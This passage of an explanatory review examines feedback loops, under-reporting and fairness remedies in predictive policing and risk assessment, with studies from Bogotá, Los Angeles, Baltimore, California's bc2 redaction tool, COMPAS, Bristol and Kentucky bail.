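The last column roughly approximates crime in general. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn of, while officers on the scene report about 6%. When officers discover so small a share, the loop nearly disappears. For drug possession, which almost nobody reports, the column for discovered crime is a better approximation.

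In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of PredPol itself, PredPol divided patrols between the two areas very differently from run to run, and it seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

Their remedy is to discount discovered crimes according to how likely a patrol was to be there. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the department discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose the districts have equal crime, and officers make 1,000 visits and discover a crime on 10% of them in each district. The 900 visits to A produce 90 records and the 100 visits to B produce 10. After the discount, each district has nine records.

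A department can filter its data this way without changing the vendor's software. With filtered data, both the urn model and PredPol settled around the correct shares in the simulations, although PredPol's results remained noisy. Filtering adjusts for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers arrest people for loitering in A and ignore it in B, A will still appear to have more crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not track the true rates.

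### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues studied what happens when reported crime does not track true crime rates. They used a 2014 survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and, if so, whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

The team generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey's figures, then removed the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it mark 50 cells a day, each one kilometer square. A model trained on all the crimes marked about the right number of cells in every district. The model trained on reported crimes marked only 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% do. In Rafael Uribe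 Uribe, where 15% do, a cell needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it.

A model that averaged recent crime counts made similar errors, so the errors come mainly from the data, not the earthquake method. The simulation also had no feedback, because patrols did not affect crime or reporting.

One correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of marked cells in each district closer to the truth, but it often marked the wrong cells. If a cell in Usaquén has ten crimes and the reporting rate is 13%, there is about a one-in-four chance that nobody reports any of them, and dividing zero by 13% still gives zero. Correcting individual cells would require a reliable survey in hundreds of small areas, and existing surveys usually record where victims live rather than where the crime happened.

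The districts that lost patrols in the simulation were not all poor. They included Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest. The survey data do not include race, but in an American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial combinations. A forecast based on those reports could send too many patrols to Black neighborhoods even if police treated every call alike.

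Police conduct can also reduce crime reporting. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighborhoods became far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If harsh patrols have the same effect, they could create a different loop, in which residents stop calling, recorded crime falls and police follow the forecast by withdrawing patrols from people who still need help. Officers also affect reports more directly. Richardson and colleagues describe New York commanders who went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012.

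*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to reveal gaps in reporting by comparing areas with similar crime patterns and flagging those whose reporting looks unusual. It does not estimate how many crimes are missing from the records.

### A randomized trial in Los Angeles

The evidence above comes from simulations and documents. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a field experiment with officers in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Akpinar and colleagues describe the research team as affiliated with PredPol.

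Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The table compares arrests under the two kinds of map, with the North Hollywood figures adjusted for an unequal number of days.

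| Division | Black or Latino share of arrests, analyst days | Black or Latino share of arrests, algorithm days | Arrests inside boxes, analyst days | Arrests inside boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly, and total arrests in each division did not change significantly. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

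This is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's did not quickly change whom police arrested across a division. It is weaker evidence about the boxes, which accounted for only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days, so even a large change in the racial makeup of arrests there would barely alter the makeup for the whole division. Arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182, and their share of arrests there rose from 49% to 56%. With so few arrests, that change in share could be due to chance.

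The trial also had no days without a map. Analysts used police data too, so if both methods sent too many patrols to Black or Latino neighborhoods, the comparison would show no difference. The trial could not isolate a feedback loop either. Days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analysts, and new records from both kinds of day presumably entered the same database, so any distortion from the algorithm's patrols could have affected the analysts' later maps.

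Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest, and could not tell whether arrests were already biased. They limit their conclusion to forecasts based on reported property crimes, and say that pessimism may be justified for models that use arrests or focus on discretionary offenses.

### A simulation of Baltimore

The Los Angeles trial compared two kinds of map over a fairly short period, so it does not show how they would differ after months of feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 days of this feedback in Baltimore, starting with real crime records from 2019. It compares PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers to the areas where recent crimes are densest. One hot-spot map used the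 past month of records, and another used at least a year.

The simulation's eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assaults), and whether the data included victims' reports as well as crimes that officers detected. After each simulated day, the newly detected and reported crimes went into the data for the next forecast.

PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, meaning that its patrols detected the largest share of crimes. It also had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five settings, and in six after accounting for crime. But its fairness deteriorated more often than that of the hot-spot maps, as the number of settings in which each gap grew shows:

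| Gap that grew over 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, past month | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in patrols between neighborhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police presence | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police presence relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, though the simple racial gap in police presence usually changed fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the map with the longer history was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's early advantage might therefore disappear over a longer period, but 300 days is too short to tell.

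The direction of the racial gap depended on which crimes the model used. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol increasingly favored Black neighborhoods for patrols. With all crimes, it shifted patrols toward White neighborhoods in most settings. The neighborhoods that version most often overpoliced included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. A neighborhood was overpoliced if its share of officers exceeded its share of recorded crime. Some racial gaps shrank only because patrols were moving from one group's neighborhoods to the other's, so the gaps could have widened again later.

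Several assumptions make these results a poor guide to the real size of the effect. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so three officers would detect 87.5% of crimes. Real patrols find far fewer burglaries and assaults, so the high detection rate probably exaggerates the loop. The simulation also treated police records as a complete list of crimes and, in the settings with victims' reports, gave every neighborhood the same 40% reporting rate, which excludes the differences in reporting found in Bogotá. It also assumed that patrols did not deter crime.

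### What a harmful loop requires

A forecast creates a harmful loop only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Officers follow it.** A map that patrols ignore cannot change the records.
- **Their presence adds records.** This is likely for drugs, loitering and traffic offenses. It is less likely for burglary. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests.
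- **The new records return to the model without an adjustment for patrols.** A model trained only on victims' reports avoids most of this, provided that patrols don't change how often people report.
- **Deterrence does not cancel the effect.** Serious violent crime fell by 34% in Pittsburgh's temporary hot spots, which would lower later forecasts for those places. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols reduced crime.
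- **The resulting patrols do more harm than good.** Residents may face needless stops and arrests, or another neighborhood may lose protection it needs.

A strict cutoff can strengthen the loop. If a department patrols only the top ten areas, the eleventh gets no officers, even if its forecast is almost identical to the tenth's. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues in which hot spots emerged this way from crimes scattered at random. When the researchers removed the feedback, no hot spots formed.

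Departments could test some of these conditions by withholding extra patrols from a few randomly chosen marked cells, then comparing records from marked cells with and without the extra patrols. More drug arrests in the cells with extra patrols would be a sign that patrols were adding to the data behind the forecast, while fewer reported burglaries there would suggest that patrols were preventing crime.

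## Correcting the records, the target or the model

Analysts can correct a forecast after police have made the records, either by discounting the crimes that patrols discover or by training only on victims' reports. Another approach is to change how officials make the decisions that go into the records. Analysts can also change a model's inputs or its label, or limit how its predictions differ between groups.

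### Race-blind charging in California

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make their initial charging decisions from police narratives that omit names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin color. The state encouraged offices to automate the redaction, which is difficult because the software must remove "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a suspect but not when it describes a car.

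Walia and colleagues developed a free tool for this called bc2, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of California's 58 counties, 29 reported using it, 17 used something else, 5 said they were not complying, and 7 did not reply. The tool works in four steps:

1. Software converts the police report, which may be a poor scan, into text.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, finds the narrative in that text.
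3. The same model replaces names, racial terms and other cues with neutral labels, such as "Victim 3".
4. The software compares the result with the original and tries again if the model has changed much else.

To test bc2, the team collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. For 1,067 of them, a more capable language model searched the redacted narratives for anything bc2 had missed, and the team used a sample of human checks to correct for that model's errors. Bc2 had removed everything the law requires from 96.7% of the narratives. This standard is strict, since one missed name in 10,000 words counts as a failure. An earlier version of bc2 left at least one of its targeted cues in 30% of narratives, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Better instructions cut that rate to 6.7%, though it may be somewhat higher on new reports because the team tested the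 fixes on the same reports where it had found the errors.

A narrative that meets the legal standard can still reveal race, for example through an address, so bc2 also removes neighborhoods, businesses, landmarks, hairstyles and eye color. To measure what remains, the team had a language model rate 1,445 narratives for racial clues, including clothing, religion and vehicles. A logistic regression then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-White. The table shows how often the regression would rank a non-White arrestee above a White one from the same county, compared with 50% for guessing.

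| Information available | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Everything in the narrative | 82.1% |
| What remains after the legally required redactions | 70.2% |
| What remains after bc2's additional redactions | 62.7% |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and the alleged offense | 52.9% |

Prosecutors have to know the basic facts, so redaction could not lower the figure much below 52.9%. The legal standard leaves 17.3 points above that level, and bc2's additional redactions remove 7.5 of them, or 43.1% of the remaining signal when calculated before rounding. This estimate assumes that bc2 catches every cue it targets, because the team deleted the ratings for those cues instead of rating bc2's actual output. An experienced prosecutor may also recognize clues that a language model overlooks.

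These figures measure redaction, and none shows whether it changes how prosecutors charge people. Walia and colleagues have completed a randomized trial on that question, but their paper does not give the results. The effect could be small, since the evidence that prosecutors respond to a suspect's race is mixed. Walia and colleagues also warn that in a county where most defendants are Black, prosecutors using blind review might assume that every defendant is Black and treat everyone more harshly.

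Redaction cannot correct an unfair arrest, either. Suppose officers arrest Black people for a shove but White people only for a punch, and write "assaulted the victim" in both cases. A prosecutor who reads the redacted files will charge both groups alike, although their conduct differed. Race-blind charging might make charges a fairer input for a model, but it would not change arrest counts.

### Dropping and reweighting arrests

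An analyst who can't change officials' decisions can leave out the records that depend most on discretion. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) tries this with data on 300,000 people arraigned (brought to a first court hearing) in a large American city. Berk and Elzarka wanted a tool that critics would accept, whether or not their complaints about bias were correct. They removed all juvenile arrests and all adult arrests for minor offenses such as loitering, but kept adult arrests for serious crimes. Their model forecast whether each person would have no new arrest, a nonviolent arrest or a violent arrest after release.

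The model trained on everyone forecast a violent arrest for 12% of White offenders and 12% of Black offenders, and the paper reports no compelling evidence of unfairness. That result is doubtful. In the counts for this comparison, about 10% of each group had a violent arrest, but elsewhere the paper gives the rates as 7% for White offenders and 11% for Black offenders. With about 150,000 people in the comparison, chance can't explain the discrepancy. Both groups look like random samples of the whole dataset, so the analysis may have failed to separate people by race.

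Berk and Elzarka then trained the model on White offenders only and applied it to everyone. This prevents any bias in Black people's rearrests (label bias) from affecting what the model learns. But the inputs still come from each person's own record, so any bias in those records (feature bias) remains. If the same offending leads to more arrests for Black people, a model trained on White offenders will overestimate Black people's past offending.

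The White-trained model forecast more violence among Black offenders, so Berk and Elzarka tried two further adjustments.

| Version of the White-trained model | White offenders forecast to have a violent arrest | Black offenders forecast to have a violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| No further adjustment | 9% | 16% |
| Square root of Black offenders' prior arrests | 9% | 21% |
| Less weight on violent rearrests in training | 3% | 5% |

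Taking the square root of prior arrest counts, which turns nine arrests into three, was meant to offset excess arrests. But it widened the gap, probably because the model had been trained on unaltered counts and predicted poorly from the altered ones. Halving the counts made almost no difference.

Giving less weight to violent rearrests narrowed the gap in percentage points, but mainly by making the model forecast less violence for everyone. The gap grew in relative terms, with Black offenders going from 1.6 times to twice as likely as White offenders to receive a forecast of violence. The model also correctly identified only 9% of the people who were later arrested for a violent crime, down from about 27%.

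Berk and Elzarka acknowledge that giving less weight to violent arrests also gives less weight to victims. In 2018, 92% of the people killed in the city were Black. The adjustment would make the model fairer if violent arrests exaggerated Black people's share of violence, but victims' descriptions of their attackers give little support for that. The case for dropping minor arrests is stronger, because officers have more choice about whether to make them.

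### Modeling how crimes become arrests

An analyst can also keep all the records and estimate the behavior behind them. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model is hierarchical because one layer describes the unobserved behavior and another describes the resulting arrests. As in any Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior distribution, and uses the data to narrow that range.

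Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' model of neighborhood and arrests shows why the starting range matters so much. In that model, α is the direct effect of enforcement (Z) on arrests (A), β is the link between neighborhood and behavior, and γ is the effect of behavior on arrests. Since the records don't show behavior, combining the equations leaves

A = (α + γβ)Z + noise

The sum α + γβ can therefore be estimated from the records, but its parts cannot. Suppose the sum is 0.2 and γ is 0.4. If β is 0, then α is 0.2, and enforcement alone accounts for the extra arrests in heavily policed neighborhoods. If β is 0.5, then α is 0, and differences in behavior account for all of them. Both explanations fit the arrests equally well, and more arrest records would not distinguish them.

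The missing information has to come from the prior distribution, which was nearly correct in Mikhaeil and colleagues' simulation but would be a guess for real crime.

Their diabetes example shows how the method works when outside information is available. About 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those who have insurance. Researchers can estimate these shares because a national health survey tests people's blood as well as asking about diagnoses. Suppose 7.1% of uninsured people and 8.4% of insured people have a diagnosis. Since only 71% of uninsured diabetics and 84% of insured diabetics are diagnosed, dividing 7.1% by 0.71 and 8.4% by 0.84 gives the same true diabetes rate for both groups, 10%. A model trained on diagnoses alone would wrongly predict that uninsured people are less likely to have diabetes.

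Mikhaeil and colleagues make a similar correction for individuals by assuming that diabetes must be more severe before an uninsured person gets a diagnosis. Their predictions were close to those of a model trained on the blood tests.

For crime, the method is most useful for testing how much a prediction depends on guesswork. If one defendant appears riskier than another when β is 0 but safer when β is 0.5, arrest records can't show which of them is more dangerous.

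### The cost of a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint is a requirement about results, such as equal detention rates for each racial group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, calculated how much public safety courts might lose by adopting one. They define the value of a detention rule as

value = E[Y × d] − c × E[d] = E[d × (p − c)]

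Here d is 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 if it does not. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime after being released, and p is the estimated chance that Y is 1. The number c is the burden of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime.

Without a constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk p is at least the threshold c, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each group. Suppose the thresholds are 10% for White defendants and 20% for Black defendants. The court will then detain a White defendant with an 11% risk of violent crime and release a Black defendant with a 19% risk. Reversing 100 such pairs of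 decisions would prevent about eight violent crimes without detaining more people.

The team estimated this tradeoff for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, using the data behind the COMPAS dispute and a new risk model that did not include race. In each simulation, the court detained 30% of defendants. When it applied a single risk threshold to everyone, it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. The table shows the results when the court had to meet a constraint.

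| Constraint | Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal detention rates | 9% |
| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% |

Because the number of people detained stays the same, the whole increase comes from detaining lower-risk people instead of higher-risk ones. Under statistical parity, 17% of those detained would have been released under the single threshold.

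"Violent crime" in these results means an arrest for violence within two years. Most pretrial detention is much shorter, so the percentages don't estimate how much crime would rise before trial. The effect also varies with the setting, and was small in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of New York bail decisions.

Separate thresholds can be more accurate if police catch different shares of offenders. If police caught twice as large a share of Black violent offenders as of White ones, a court would need to set the threshold for predicted risk of arrest twice as high for Black defendants to hold everyone to the same standard of conduct. For robbery and assault, however, police arrest a smaller share of Black suspects than of White suspects. If the same is true of reoffending, correcting for undetected violence would increase the estimated harm from these constraints.

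### Is the cost overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that studies like this one exaggerate the loss from constraining a model because they measure accuracy against biased arrests. A constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests could make it better at predicting crime. This is possible in principle, and leaving neighborhood out of a model can have the same effect. But their evidence that it happens with COMPAS is weak.

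They first try to show that race causes higher COMPAS scores, using three methods. One gives more weight to people who are underrepresented in their racial group, such as older Black defendants, so that the groups become comparable. Another matches similar people of different races. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly divides the data into groups of similar people and compares scores by race within each group. Black people's scores were 12 to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, depending on the method.

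All three methods can isolate the effect of race only if the data include every other important difference between the groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. The variables in their appendix include age, sex, marital status, custody status and the agency involved, but not criminal history, current charge or income. COMPAS uses prior arrests, so if two people matched on the listed variables, the one with more prior arrests would tend to score higher. Biased policing may explain some of those arrests, but this analysis can't show how many.

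The paper is also inconsistent about what the gap measures. One passage describes it as a difference in recidivism between similar Black and White people, which would be relevant to bias in arrests. But the appendix gives the COMPAS score as the outcome, and a gap in scores is not evidence about who police arrest.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's claim that models amplify bias has the same problem. In the dataset, Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high score. When they trained a logistic regression on that dataset, the ratio in its predictions was 2.7. If the training labels were COMPAS scores, this shows that a second model exaggerated the disparity in COMPAS scores, not that COMPAS exaggerated a disparity in arrests.

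A cutoff can produce this kind of amplification by itself. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, and a model's only input is each person's group. Its estimates of 60% and 40% will be correct, but a 50% cutoff will label everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second. Courts that see only the labels could be misled, and giving them the probabilities would help.

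Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained models with fairness constraints and compared the predictions with two years of follow-up data on 1,244 people. The paper uses "positive" to mean high risk in one place and low risk in another. Only the low-risk meaning gives a plausible rearrest rate for the tables, about 35%. On that reading, their counts give these results:

| Model | Predictions that matched the arrest record | People rated high risk | People with a new arrest rated low risk |
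|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, first run | 74.2% | 300 | 231 of 441 |
| Equal shares rated low risk | 65.9% | 23 | 421 of 441 |
| No constraint, second run | 76.5% | 431 | 151 of 441 |
| Designed to equalize error rates | 75.9% | 219 | 261 of 441 |

The model with equal shares achieves equality by rating 98% of people low risk. Compared with the unconstrained model, it rates 190 more people with a new arrest as low risk, and 87 fewer people without one as high risk. Hidden offending could only make this loss of accuracy larger than the table shows, because the unconstrained model was right about any of those 87 people who reoffended without getting caught. For the two models to be equally accurate about actual offending, more than 50 of the 190 people would have to have been arrested for something they did not do. Wrongful arrests happen, but the study has no data on them.

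The model designed to equalize error rates supports their position better, because it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Among people with no new arrest, it reduced the share rated high risk from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others. But it rated only half as many people high risk overall, so the comparison mixes the effects of fairness and leniency. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the number of people detained constant.

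Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's objection to the choice of target is stronger. A judge worried about violence gains little from a forecast that counts an arrest for driving with an expired license. They also cite research showing that several models can be about equally accurate but produce different racial disparities, so developers have good reason to look for the one with the smallest disparity. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues did use arrests for violent crime as their target, and still found that reducing disparities involved a tradeoff. Neither team can measure how accurately a model predicts actual offending, because both sets of follow-up data record only arrests.

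### Standard corrections in Bristol

Developers often rely on general-purpose methods for reducing unfairness, many available as ready-made software. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on forecasts of recorded crime in Bristol, England. The data cover 34 wards (voting districts) from 2016 to 2022, and the inputs describe residents, local jobs and schoolchildren.

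The team defined unfairness as a difference in average error between wards with a high and a low share of a racial or religious group. If forecasts are wrong by 12 crimes per 1,000 residents in one set of wards and by 5 in the other, the gap is 7. The four methods were:

- copying rows from the smaller set of wards until both sets are the same size
- blending pairs of rows to create artificial ones
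- copying rows and adding small random changes
- giving rows from the smaller set more weight in training

Bo and colleagues report 128 tests of corrections, covering four groups, four types of model and two ways of dividing the data. Only nine tests reduced the gap by more than 25%, and only three of those nine used the more realistic division, in which models trained on earlier years forecast 2022. Some corrections made the gap much larger. For one model, copying rows with random changes increased the gap for wards with many Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4.

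Bo and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to changes over time. Recorded crime fell during the Covid lockdowns, more children qualified for free school meals after 2018, and the population data came from a single census in 2021. The methods worked better when the team split the rows at random instead of by year, which supports this explanation.

The small number of wards probably also matters. Chinese residents make up 7.6% of the population in the Central ward but less than 1% in most others, so the "high" set may contain only one or two wards, and copying their rows adds no new information. Wards with a lot of crime also tend to have larger errors, even if the forecasts are equally good in percentage terms.

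Removing race and religion from the inputs changed some gaps more than others. In one model, the gap for White residents fell from 2.5 to 0.6, while the gap for Chinese residents barely moved, from 13.4 to 13.5. Bo and colleagues describe the differences as slight, which is true of the largest gap but not of some smaller ones.

### Evidence from outside police records

All the Bristol tests compared forecasts with recorded crime. A model with no gap on that measure could still underestimate crime in wards where victims rarely call the police. To detect such an error, an auditor needs evidence that does not depend on police decisions, and the right evidence depends on the remedy.

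| Remedy | What an auditor needs to know | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind charging | Whether prosecutors make different decisions | Random assignment of cases to redacted or ordinary review |
| Dropping or reweighting arrests | Whether those arrests overstate one group's offending | Victims' descriptions of offenders; confidential self-reports |
| Bayesian correction | How neighborhood relates to behavior | Local surveys of offending |
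| Separate thresholds | What share of offenders police catch in each group | Interviews with released defendants |
| Corrections to crime forecasts | How much crime goes unreported in each area | Local victim surveys; hospital records of injuries |

For a risk assessment instrument, the most useful evidence might be confidential interviews with a random sample of released defendants, linked to their scores and arrest records. An auditor could then estimate what share of reoffenders in each racial group the police caught, and whether people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend across groups. The interviews would not cover defendants who stayed in jail. People might also hide offenses, but the auditor could partly gauge their honesty by checking whether they admit to arrests already on file.

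The sample would have to be large. If police catch about half of reoffenders, estimating the difference between two groups' catch rates to within five percentage points takes about 770 reoffenders in each group. If 30% of people reoffend, the study would need nearly 2,600 interviews per group. A study of that size would easily detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 40%. It might not settle a dispute like the one in Pennsylvania, which could depend on whether police missed as few as 7% of White reoffenders.

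## What the prediction is used for and which rules apply

It could take thousands of interviews to learn whether police catch more reoffenders in one racial group than in another. Officials can decide much sooner what a high score will lead to, and that decision affects who suffers from the score's errors.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, and 300 in each group will reoffend if nobody intervenes. Police arrest people in Group A more readily, so a model trained on arrests flags 200 people in Group A and only 100 in Group B.

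| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would reoffend | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would reoffend | 180 | 240 |

If judges detain everyone the model flags, Group A suffers more, because 80 of its members go to jail needlessly, compared with 40 in Group B. If flagged people instead get a social worker who can arrange housing or drug treatment, Group B does worse, because the model misses 240 members who need help, compared with 180 in Group A.

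Surveillance is closer to detention than to an offer of help, because it can harm the people who are flagged. If a flag leads to more police stops, it can add arrests to a person's record and start a feedback loop. With a triage tool such as EBIT, as with an offer of help, the harm falls on people who are not selected.

### Ranking people for help in Los Angeles

*Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanors. A new unit in the office wanted to offer social services, sometimes as part of a plea agreement, to people who repeatedly had cases there. Cases moved too fast for staff to write a service plan after an arrest, and the team assumed staff could prepare about 150 plans in advance.

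The model ranked 415,614 people with more than one past case or jail booking by their chance of a new case or booking within six months. In the first half of 2017, 4.4% of them had one, compared with 109 of the 150 people ranked highest (73%). The team later received data for the second half of the year, when 104 of the 150 people on a new list (69%) had a new case or booking.

A new case or booking is the right label here, even though it is a poor proxy for crime, because a plan takes effect only if the person returns. Uneven policing still affects who gets on the list. Being on the list changes nothing until the person has a new case, so the outcome is known for everyone and the design avoids selective labels.

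The team chose its fairness measure based on the same facts. A false positive wastes some staff time but does little harm to the person, who never needs the plan. A false negative means that someone returns and no plan is ready. But 18,374 people returned and the unit could prepare only 150 plans, so the false negative rate was above 99% for every group, which made the groups look almost identical. The team therefore used recall, the share of returning people who had been on the list. Recall was 0.66% for White people and 0.81% for the highest group. Hispanic people were considerably underrepresented.

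The team set a slightly different cutoff for each group to equalize recall. With the list kept at 150 people, the share who returned fell from 72.7% (109 people) to 70.7% (106 people). Keeping everyone on the original list and adding people from underrepresented groups instead would have required 218 plans.

Equal recall gives each group help in proportion to its current rate of return, so it would not narrow existing gaps. The team also offered a version with higher recall for groups with higher rates of return. On a list of 150 people, this version was just as accurate and kept the number of Black people close to the original, whereas equal recall reduced it.

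A loss of three correct predictions is small, but the study measured only who would get a plan. It assumed that the plans would help, and Rodolfa and colleagues say the office needs to test this. They also warn that the list could do harm if another agency used it. A police department could use the same 150 names to decide whom to watch.

### Mayson's case for support

Mayson argues that officials should usually respond to risk with support. In her view, removing inputs or adjusting scores can't stop predictions from reflecting past inequality, but officials can change how they use those predictions.

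She separates risk from blame. Blame is a moral judgment about something a person has done, and it can justify punishment. Risk is an estimate of what may happen, and a person can be high-risk through no fault of their own. The right response to risk is therefore whatever prevents the most harm with the least burden. Detention prevents some crime while it lasts, but it is expensive and may make people more likely to offend later. It also adds to the disadvantages that made many detainees high-risk.

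Mayson considers three objections:

- **Crime also has social causes, so the argument might seem to rule out punishment.** She replies that punishment has other purposes, such as retribution and expressing condemnation, whereas managing risk is only about consequences.
- **Some people are too dangerous for support alone.** She accepts this and would still allow the detention of a few people who pose an acute threat.
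- **Support might look like coddling criminals.** She answers that courts could still punish people for what they have done.

Her main example is a federal reentry court in Philadelphia, where she once volunteered. It accepts people leaving prison who score as medium or high risk for violence on the PCRA, the federal probation tool, and helps them with housing, jobs, old fines and suspended licenses. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not take part. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the court's own report, and people who join may be more motivated than those who don't.

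Some police departments use a strategy called focused deterrence, which is supposed to combine social services with a threat of harsher punishment for the people most likely to be involved in violence. Mayson notes that the services tend to be left out in practice, and cites early evidence from Chicago that they were never delivered.

Mayson writes that if a high score brings support, a higher false positive rate benefits the group that has it, but this holds only if there is enough help for everyone. In Los Angeles, someone else could have used each place on the list that went to a person who didn't return. Even a court that detains only acute threats still has to predict who they are, so the racial disparity would remain in the cases with the most at stake.

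### Huq's test of net burden

Huq would judge tools that allocate coercion, such as stops and detention, by whether they leave a disadvantaged racial group better or worse off overall, including the long-term effects on its social position. He rejects the false positive rates at the center of the COMPAS dispute for this purpose because an official cannot know at the time which predictions are false and, more importantly, because detention also harms a person's children and neighborhood when the prediction is correct.

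Huq counts detention's benefits to Black people as well as its harms. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, so detaining a dangerous Black defendant mostly protects other Black people. He would raise the risk threshold for detention until detaining even the lowest-risk defendant above it brings Black people at least as much benefit as harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that preventing a minor crime benefits a community by 10 units and detaining someone harms it by 2. Detention is then worthwhile when the risk of that crime is above 20%. If detention harms Black communities by 3 units, because so many of their members are already in jail, the threshold for Black defendants should be 30%. For a crime so serious that preventing it is worth 1,000 units, the thresholds are 0.2% and 0.3%, which are almost the same. Huq therefore favors a single threshold for serious violence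 and a higher one for Black people when the crime is less serious.

The test addresses a better question than a comparison of error rates does, but it is harder to apply. Huq acknowledges that there is little data on the harms and benefits of stops and bail denials. A gain for the group as a whole can also hide serious harm to the few people who go to jail. He accepts that this may matter morally, but doubts that it is a question of racial equity.

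### What judges do with a score

A score's effect also depends on whether officials follow it. Judges in Kentucky decide bail in a few minutes by phone after a court officer describes the case. The officer could tell them whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

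*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analyzed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the law, judges did not require money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points, while the share for high-risk cases hardly changed. Part of the increase may have come from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. After accounting for this, the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

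The scoring method had not changed, so judges were not simply responding to better predictions. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

Judges still departed from the recommendation often. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but the rate rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The increase was smaller than the 15-point change in bail decisions, probably because many defendants had already been paying their bail and getting out.

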